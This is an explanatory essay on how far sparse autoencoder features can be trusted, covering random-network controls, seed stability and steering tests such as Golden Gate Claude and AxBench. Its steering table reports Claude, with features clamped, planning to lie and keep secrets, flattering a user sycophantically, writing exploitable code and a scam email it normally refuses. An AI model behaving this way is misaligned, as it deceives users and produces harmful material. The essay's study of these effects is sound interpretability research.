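The researchers picked 100 random latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each latent, then used the label to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were the ones on which the latent fired. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the judge ranks a correctly highlighted passage above an incorrectly highlighted one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1.

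The trained and random versions scored similarly, while the control's scores differed from both. In the largest model, the trained version's scores seemed to fall in the later layers. A high average score from automatic labels therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything.

The latents behind those scores were different, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

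$$H_i = -\sum_t p_{i,t}\,\log p_{i,t}$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the share of latent $i$'s total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top-activating examples. A latent that fires only on "span" has a value of zero. If the logarithm is base 2, a latent that fires equally on eight tokens has a value of 3.

The value rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random ones and did not rise in the same way, so their latents mostly responded to one token or a few. Such a latent is easy to label, because "fires on the word 'span'" fully explains it. The test gives it a high score for the same reason it gives one to an excellent abstract latent.

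The researchers narrowed their claim between versions of the paper. In the first, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they wrote that SAEs might offer only limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they claim only that average label scores can't show whether SAEs capture more from trained models than from random ones. The evidence supports the later claim much better, because their measure of spread did distinguish trained models from random ones.

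### How a random network produces readable examples

A random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time. Suppose that the activations entering the network are a sum of a few active properties of the text:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} + \text{noise}$$

The list $\mathbf{z}$ is mostly zeros, and each column of $\mathbf{D}$ is the direction for one property. One entry of $\mathbf{z}$ might be 1 when the token is "span" and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights $\mathbf{W}$ gives

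$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z} + \text{new noise}$$

The directions have changed, but $\mathbf{z}$ is the same, so an SAE trained on the output can still find a direction that is active exactly when the token is "span", and its top examples will all contain that word. In the control version of Pythia, "span" has a different random vector each time it appears, so the SAE has no consistent direction to find.

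Real networks also have nonlinear steps. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data with a known structure through a small random network with ReLU, the structure survived. Unstructured noise also came out of such a network looking nearly as sparse as structured data did. A random network might therefore preserve patterns in the text, add apparent patterns of its own, or do both, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more.

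Preserved word identity can't easily explain some of Anthropic's test results, though. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on the bridge's name in Greek, Japanese and Russian. If every token had a random vector, those names would have no direction in common. Trained token vectors could explain some of this, because words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. The most informative control for the bridge feature would therefore keep the trained token vectors and randomise the rest of the network.

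### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and put the randomness in the SAE. Their main tests use the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- In the frozen decoder version, each latent's direction is random and never changes during training.
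- In the soft-frozen version, each direction also starts out random but can move a little, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or more.
- In the frozen encoder version, the weights that decide which text activates each latent are random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They report that the restricted SAEs score almost as well as ordinary ones on automatic labels (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing finds the latent that best predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures its accuracy. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same.

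These figures don't all come from the same restricted SAE. The full results for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, show that a different version did best on each of the last two tests:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

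The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{start}} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to the start. Training can choose $\mathbf{u}$ freely, so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept's true direction. Two random directions in Gemma's space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a great deal, even if it can't match the true direction closely. Both kinds of frozen decoder also leave the encoder free to learn, and the encoder decides which passages appear as a latent's examples.

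The frozen encoder is therefore the best control for a gallery of example texts. About 30% of its latents had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. The ordinary SAE did much better, with an average accuracy of 0.90, but 30% is a lot of readable latents for a dictionary whose firing patterns come from random weights. At the same rate, a dictionary of 73,728 latents would have about 22,000 readable ones, easily enough to fill a gallery.

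Korznikov and colleagues' examples of labels for the best-scoring soft-frozen and frozen encoder latents include "terms related to measurements and quantities" and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Both labels are broader than a single word, and a report could showcase either one. Random controls can therefore produce latents that aren't limited to a single token, although these controls apply to a trained model, whose activations already group related words together.

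The causal editing score averages whether an edit changed the target fact and whether it left the others alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance in the activations and scored 0.485 on editing, while the ordinary SAE scored 0.527. A small gap on this test can therefore mean that edits with either dictionary have little effect.

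Ordinary SAEs also beat the restricted ones more often than a reader would expect from the headline figures. Across 30 comparisons, each with three training runs per SAE, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

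### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data with a known list. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time to match the data. A direction counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

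When every direction appeared equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three of the 3,200), yet they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were common and others rare, as concepts are in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

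Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. The artificial test shows that a dictionary can reach a similar figure while most of its latents match none of the concepts in the data. It doesn't show that this happened in Claude, because the four designs tested don't include the older one that Templeton and colleagues used, and because the artificial concepts appeared independently of one another, whereas real ones often occur together.

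The SAEs in the artificial test recovered almost only the most common directions. Good reconstruction is therefore a weaker explanation for showcased features that represent rare concepts than for those that represent common ones. This slightly favours the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which represents a rare concept.

### Looking for abstract latents in the controls

The controls are a serious problem for average scores, but less so for an individual showcased feature that has passed harder tests. In a comment on Anthropic's shuffled-weights check, Bloom suggested looking for whole classes of highly nontrivial latents that never appear in random networks.

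The code error feature is a natural candidate for one that a random network would lack, because it fired on a typo in code but not on the same typo in ordinary prose. A latent that tracked only word identity would have fired on both. But Heap and colleagues drew their latents at random, and none of these studies tested for a code error latent in a random network. Searching a random network's dictionary with Anthropic's prompts would be easy, and finding no such latent would make the showcased feature much more convincing.

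A failed search would still leave a difficulty that Bloom raised. Training a language model to predict text encourages it to represent patterns in that text. When a latent matches such a pattern, it can be hard to tell whether the model uses the pattern or the pattern is merely present in the activations. Comparisons with random networks can show that a pattern doesn't appear without training, but not whether or how a trained model uses it.

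The layer a dictionary is trained on also matters. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a study of 3.5 million latents in five models, found that latents for a single token and its variants are concentrated in the first layer. Such latents should be less common in Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries, which come from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Training the same dictionary twice

The other control is to train a second SAE on the same model and text, changing only the random numbers it starts from (the seed). If the latents are the model's real units, both SAEs should learn the same ones.

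EleutherAI tried this with TopK SAEs of about 32,000 latents on one layer of Pythia-160m. Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs latents across the two dictionaries to maximize the overall similarity of their directions. Only 53% of latents counted as shared, meaning that their cosine similarity with their partner was above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

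Adding a third run lowered the share of latents found only in the original run from 47% to 35%. If every latent had the same independent chance of reappearing in each run, the share would have fallen to about 22% ($0.47 \times 0.47$). So some latents are much easier to find again than others. The latents that fired most often tended to be shared between runs.

A latent found in only one training run can look as good in a report as one found in several. EleutherAI scored labels for more than 7,000 latents. The lowest-scoring latents were not shared between runs, but a significant number of unshared latents scored highly. A report could showcase one of these, and readers could not tell that a second run would have missed it.

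Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found less overlap in a larger dictionary, where only 30% of 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in several layers of three models. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on activation strength were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the features a model uses.

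These results give conflicting evidence about whether Anthropic's showcased features would reappear in a repeated training run. Templeton and colleagues used the more stable design, but their largest dictionary has 256 times as many latents as the one with 30% overlap. EleutherAI found that overlap fell as TopK dictionaries grew. Nobody has published a repeated run of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

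Bricken and colleagues did publish one for their small model, and they made the test harder by training the language model again as well. They matched each latent with the one in the second dictionary whose activity was most similar. All four of their showcased features did better than the typical latent:

| Latent | Correlation with its closest match in the second run |
|---|---|
| DNA | 0.92 |
| Hebrew | 0.92 |
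| Arabic script | 0.91 |
| base64 | 0.85 |
| Median of all latents | 0.72 |
| Median of neurons | 0.46 |

This is good evidence that the four showcased features weren't accidents of one run, but also evidence that they make the rest of the dictionary look more reproducible than it is. Half of the latents had a best match with a correlation below 0.72, while a reader who knew only the showcased four would have expected about 0.9.

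### Which latents come back

Two or three runs can't show how likely a particular latent is to reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They took one run as a reference and looked for each of its latents in the other 95:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a latent whose cosine similarity to } i \text{ is at least } 0.7}{95}$$

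The average was about 0.75, but many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The researchers call a latent stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time.

The word "substring" appears in the automatic labels of 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in those of 4.1% of unstable latents and 32.0% of stable ones. Unstable latents tend to fire on word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and stable ones on phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meaning. GPT-5 correctly identified a latent's group from its label alone 88% of the time. Someone choosing appealing examples from the labels would therefore tend to pick stable latents without trying to.

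Unstable latents also matter less to the model. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

The unstable latents of one run occupy a limited region of the activation space, and those of other runs occupy nearly the same region, so they are not simply noise. Each run seems to divide this region differently. To test this explanation, the researchers built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lie in one flat plane. SAEs found the ordinary features in nearly every run, but found each of the other 20 only about a quarter of the time. An SAE can therefore find the right region without finding individual units that deserve names.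 The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

Longer training didn't solve the problem, as about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with the older ReLU design had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed activations much less accurately than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more practical remedy. They pooled the latents from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new dictionary starting from them. It was almost as accurate as an ordinary one. Researchers who publish a gallery could use the same runs to print a reappearance rate beside each latent.

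The same paper combines both controls by repeating the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labels could still score highly, but the share of stable latents fell sharply, so measuring stability revealed a failure that the label scores did not.

### Seven out of 22

Anthropic hasn't published repeated runs for Claude 3 Sonnet, but it did publish latents from dictionaries of different sizes. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Huben used the appendix of safety-related latents for a rough check. He took 22 latents from the 1M dictionary and looked for similar descriptions among those listed for the 34M dictionary. By his count, seven of the 22 had a counterpart.

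| Latent in the 1M dictionary | Closest latent listed for the 34M dictionary |
|---|---|
| Discussion of biological weapons / warfare | Biological weapons, viruses, and bioweapons |
| Villainous plots to take over the world | Expressions of desire to seize power |
| Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath | Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others |
| Betrayal, double-crossing, and friends turning on each other | None |
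| Political revolution | None |

Huben took this as evidence that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features. He wrote that if one latent in Claude were the key to making AI safe, finding it might depend on the training seed.

A commenter objected that the published list isn't exhaustive, and offered an 80% bet that someone with access to Anthropic's data could find 34M counterparts for at least some of the 15. The objection is strong, because the researchers listed latents that they had noticed and thought relevant, so a latent missing from the list may still be in the dictionary. If all 22 had counterparts and the researchers had happened to list a third of them, the tally would be the same. Huben agreed that the list might well be incomplete, but pointed out that it contains some neatly matched pairs. This suggested to him that the researchers hadn't been checking latents at random,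 and he wondered how they had found the pairs.

The count also depends on how loosely the latents are matched. The bioweapons pair is nearly identical, but a villain's plot to take over the world is not quite the same as a desire to seize power. The two dictionaries also differ in size as well as in their training runs, and a larger dictionary often splits one latent into several narrower ones. Since both dictionaries reconstruct the same layer, Anthropic could replace the count with a direct measurement by finding which of the larger dictionary's 12 million live latents is closest in direction to each of the 22.

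## What steering demonstrations such as Golden Gate Claude add

Steering gives some evidence of whether a trained model uses a particular latent, because researchers change the latent while the model runs and observe the effect on the output. Retraining a dictionary and testing random networks can't show this.

Templeton and colleagues used steering as a second test of their feature names, after specificity. They had named each feature from the texts that activate it, and then forced it on in prompts where it is normally inactive. If the model's output then fits the name, steering has given evidence for the name that the example texts couldn't.

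### How clamping works

To clamp a latent, the researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer, set the latent's strength to a fixed value, and run the remaining layers on the edited activation.

Suppose a latent's highest recorded activation is 8 and researchers clamp it to 10 times that, or 80. The edit adds 80 times the latent's direction on a token where the latent is inactive, and 74 times the direction on a token where it already fires at 6. The latent now has the same value on every token, including those in the user's question, so it no longer carries any information about the text. Researchers can also clamp a latent to a negative value, which no text can produce because the encoder never outputs one.

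### The showcased results

The strengths in this table are multiples of each feature's highest recorded value.

| Feature | Strength | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Described itself as the bridge |
| Code error | 3 | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 | Ignored a bug and gave the output that correct code would have produced |
| Addition | 5 | Said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3, and explained that it adds |
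| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote a program with a memory bug that attackers can often exploit |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Hailed a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Repeated a word it had been asked to forget and admitted that it couldn't forget |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
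| AI assistant | −2 | Said that it was a person |

The code error results are among the most convincing because turning the feature up and down had opposite effects: turning it up produced an error where there was none, and turning it down removed one that should have appeared. The invented message states that Python can't add two integers, which it can, so the model wasn't noticing a real fault. When the researchers added the symbol that marks a new line of code and clamped the feature to −5, the model rewrote the function without the typo. They call this last result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on details of the prompt.

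The internal conflict result is weaker evidence for that feature's name. Clamping another feature, which the researchers say represents openness and honesty, also made the model answer accurately. If two features with different names have the same effect, the effect can't confirm either name.

The secrecy result doesn't mean that Claude was hiding anything beforehand. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about a feature for hatred and slurs. When they clamped it to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, but they write that this doesn't mean the model would say racist things in normal use.

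### Twenty-four hours of Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, the week it published the report, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude on its website for 24 hours. This was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

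Anthropic stressed that it had made "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, without telling the model to pretend to be a bridge or training it on extra text. This fairly describes the edit, which moves the activations along a single direction. The effect was much less precise, since the bridge came up in replies to most questions, relevant or not.

The public release of Golden Gate Claude was, in one respect, better evidence than a printed example. For a printed example, researchers choose the latent, the steering strength, the prompt and the output. Anthropic chose only the latent and the strength for Golden Gate Claude, and the public chose the prompts and saw whatever the model produced. The effect held across a wide range of conversations, but the release still tested only one well-chosen latent.

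In *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked, "How much of this is kind of a demo, versus showing us typical results?" He thought concerns about selection were missing from the report's list of limitations. Templeton and colleagues call steering "remarkably effective" but don't say how many latents they clamped without getting an interesting result.

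The choice of prompt and output matters most when the change is small. One demonstration prompts the model to complete a sentence that begins "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered five completions, three with "she" and two with "he". With a feature for awareness of gender bias clamped to 5 times its maximum, it wrote that people typically complete the sentence with a feminine pronoun and explained why. The added explanation is a clear change, but one steered output and one unsteered output aren't enough to measure how much the pronouns shifted.

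Trying many settings also makes lucky results more likely. If an output has a 5% chance of fitting a feature's name by accident, a researcher who tries five strengths on each of four prompts has a $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of finding at least one match. Luck can't explain Golden Gate Claude, because an ordinary model practically never claims to be a bridge.

### Why extreme strengths say little about ordinary firings

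Most of the showcased steering strengths are far above the feature's strongest ordinary activation, and most of its ordinary activations are much weaker than that maximum.

The model's later layers don't respond in proportion, so an effect at an extreme strength needn't exist at a normal one. Imagine a neuron in a later layer that reacts to a latent of strength $f$ like this:

$$h(f) = \mathrm{ReLU}(f - 20)$$

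If the latent never goes above 8 in ordinary text, the neuron never fires. Clamping the latent to 80 makes the neuron fire at 60, which could change the output dramatically. The demonstration would then succeed even though the latent normally has no effect through this neuron.

Templeton and colleagues suspect a more favourable reason for needing high strengths. In ordinary text, a feature may fire alongside others with related meanings, so researchers who steer with only one may have to use a higher strength to get the same effect. This seems plausible for the bridge feature, since latents for "Golden Gate" and for famous landmarks also fire on the bridge's name. But it would also mean that the bridge feature normally produces only part of the effect.

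A successful steering demonstration supports a feature's name at extreme activations. Golden Gate Claude shows that the feature's direction leads the model to talk about the bridge, but not what the feature contributes when it fires weakly on a passage about some other monument. It therefore doesn't settle Robert Huben's complaint that the name fits less than a tenth of the feature's firings.

Evidence of what a latent does at ordinary strengths has to come from other tests, such as switching it off where it fires naturally. The addition feature has some evidence of this kind, since it was among the ten features with the highest attribution when the model worked out the result of code that adds numbers. Attribution estimates a feature's effect at its natural strength. Together with the steering result, this makes a better case than steering alone.

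### Directions built from the same few prompts

A model might respond to many directions in its activation space, so the researchers checked whether they needed an SAE to find good ones. They took the seven features that were easy to find with one or two short texts, all of which had steered the model successfully. From the same texts, they built a direction without the SAE:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{negative}}$$

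Each $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average last-token activation across the texts in that group. They then added multiples of $\mathbf{v}$ to the model's activations and adjusted the multiple by hand.

For gender bias and agreement, the simple direction steered about as well as the feature. In the other five cases (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the feature was useful. The researchers also collected the texts that most activated directions built this way, but couldn't interpret any of the directions from them.

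The comparison favours the SAE because it only included cases where the feature had already succeeded. There could be other cases where the simple direction works and no feature does. The SAE also learned from a huge collection of text, while a direction built from one compliment and one factual sentence includes every difference between the two sentences, not just the compliment.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, writing that their result applies when researchers have only a few examples and that other methods may work as well as features or better with more data. The comparison supports that modest claim reasonably well, although they tuned the simple directions by eye and call for more rigorous work.

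### Twenty-nine features and their side effects

Templeton and colleagues had also listed a possible problem with their method, which was that a feature's effects might differ from what the texts that activate it suggest. As of May 2024, they had seen no evidence of this. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported some evidence of it.

The researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and political views from the 34M dictionary, each at nine strengths from −20 to 20, and gave the model standard multiple-choice tests. Two tests measured general and medical knowledge, and the others measured social bias and opinions on abortion and immigration. Choosing features by subject is fairer than displaying only those that steer well, though it does not produce a random sample.

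Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did relatively little damage to the model's general knowledge for all 29 features, but accuracy dropped sharply outside this range. If these strengths use the same units as the earlier report, the showcased settings for the bridge, scam emails and slurs all lie outside it.

Within the safer range, the features often had the expected effect but also affected other subjects:

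| Feature turned up from −5 to 5 | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| The feature about immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

The nurse demonstration used the gender bias feature, but one prompt about a nurse could not have revealed that the feature affects age bias more than gender bias. The feature's name also doesn't indicate that turning it up increases measured bias. The researchers suggest that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers, which the test counts as bias.

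The abortion feature affected immigration answers over five times as much as the immigration feature did, although it doesn't appear to fire on text about immigration. The researchers conclude that there is "a disconnect between feature activation context and resulting behavior". They had identified the features by what activates them, and they see no inherent reason why that should match how the features affect the output.

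Steering gave some encouraging results. Raising the strength of a feature for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. But in a small comparison, writing instructions into the prompt gave about as much control as steering, with similar side effects.

The study has its own limits. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, so small changes could be noise. They also steered the model while it read the question, which may have changed how it understood what it was asked.

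*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar side effects in another model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Steering made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question on those tests, so extra refusals can't explain the lower scores.

### AxBench and five hundred concepts

A larger test, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), compared SAE latents with other ways of controlling a model. It used two layers each of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and sampled 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's labels. The researchers didn't select latents for how well they steered, so the results are much better evidence than a gallery is about what happens when somebody clamps a latent because of its label.

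For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to measure the result. A language model scored each answer as 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

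If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. Golden Gate Claude would get full marks for including the concept, but it could score 0 overall if it answered a question about taxes with a story about the bridge.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.543 |
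| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 |

The lowest score above 0 is 1, which an answer gets if it scores 1 on all three measures. SAE steering's average of 0.165 therefore means that at most about one in six of its answers included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, even to the lower standard. Prompting beat SAE steering on about 95% of concepts.

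The fourth method in the table is essentially the simple direction that Templeton and colleagues built from a few texts. With 144 examples per concept, it did better than the SAE latents, which supports their caveat that the advantage of features might disappear with more data.

Wu and colleagues blame the poor result partly on the labels, which they say often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, so they used the 144 examples to find the latent that best detected each concept. These latents detected concepts much better than the originals, with an average score of 0.917 against 0.695, where guessing would score 0.5. But they steered slightly worse, scoring 0.157 against 0.165, so a latent's ability to detect a concept seems to be separate from its ability to produce it.

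### Latents that respond and latents that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two abilities separately. They started from the 20 words that each latent's direction most promotes. A latent gets a high input score if the words that activate it most strongly are also on that list. To get the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turned the latent up to see whether it made the words on the list more likely:

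$$S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked word from the list, $r$ is its rank among all possible next words, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. When that word ranks near the top, $P$ is roughly $p$.

Two latents from Gemma 2 illustrate the difference:

| | Latent for "primary" | Latent for "hair" |
|---|---|---|
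| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Moderate steering | No visible effect on the subject | A fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair |
| Strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

The "primary" latent would look very good in a feature browser, because the texts it fires on match the words it promotes. But steering it never produced useful text about the concept. At high strength, the model continued as if the last word had been "primary", which explains the repeated "school".

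Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of the two Gemma models. A latent rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. In a separate steering test, a cut-off of just 0.01 on the output score removed about 60% of the latents.

Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, and Anthropic's Claude dictionaries come from the middle layer. This suggests that a middle-layer feature with a strong, easily recognised effect is a good choice for display partly because it is unusual. Low scores don't rule out an effect, though, because both measures depend on lists of single words and would miss a more abstract role.

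Choosing latents by output score improved the AxBench results. For Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents that scored at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing with Wu and colleagues' original SAE scores, which were lower than Arad and colleagues' scores even without the filter. The filter also discards the latents that steer badly, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts.

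### Tests from 2026

Better labels also help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They labeled a latent "baseball", for example, if it fired often in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They kept the 50 best matches from each of 11 forums and also removed latents with very low output scores.

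Steering with these latents came close to LoRA on AxBench but fell short of prompting. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Latents that fit human tags well therefore tended to have the effects their labels suggest, even when nobody had selected them for their effects. This result is more favorable to showcased features than Arad and colleagues' findings, but the two are compatible because a latent can follow the subject of a whole post without firing on the particular words it promotes.

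These latents still made up at most about 0.4% of a dictionary of 131,000, since 50 matches from each of 11 forums give no more than 550 per layer. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered 100 randomly chosen latents using their Neuronpedia labels, the results were largely consistent with AxBench's poor ones. They also found cases where the language model scoring the answers gave 0 even though the concept was plainly present, so some of the scores may be too low.

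They call steering "controlled damage", which makes it less useful for products than prompting. They think it is more useful in research, for checking that a feature's label reflects the model and not just the texts used to choose the label. One label passed this check in Golden Gate Claude.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) casts doubt on the idea that one latent best represents a concept. In its tests of several steering methods and tasks, choosing the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour did not give the best steering. Latents whose directions were close to that of a probe for the behaviour steered about equally well. The paper suggests also using latents that have split off from the same concept, so a showcased feature that steers well may have neighbours that would have done just as well.
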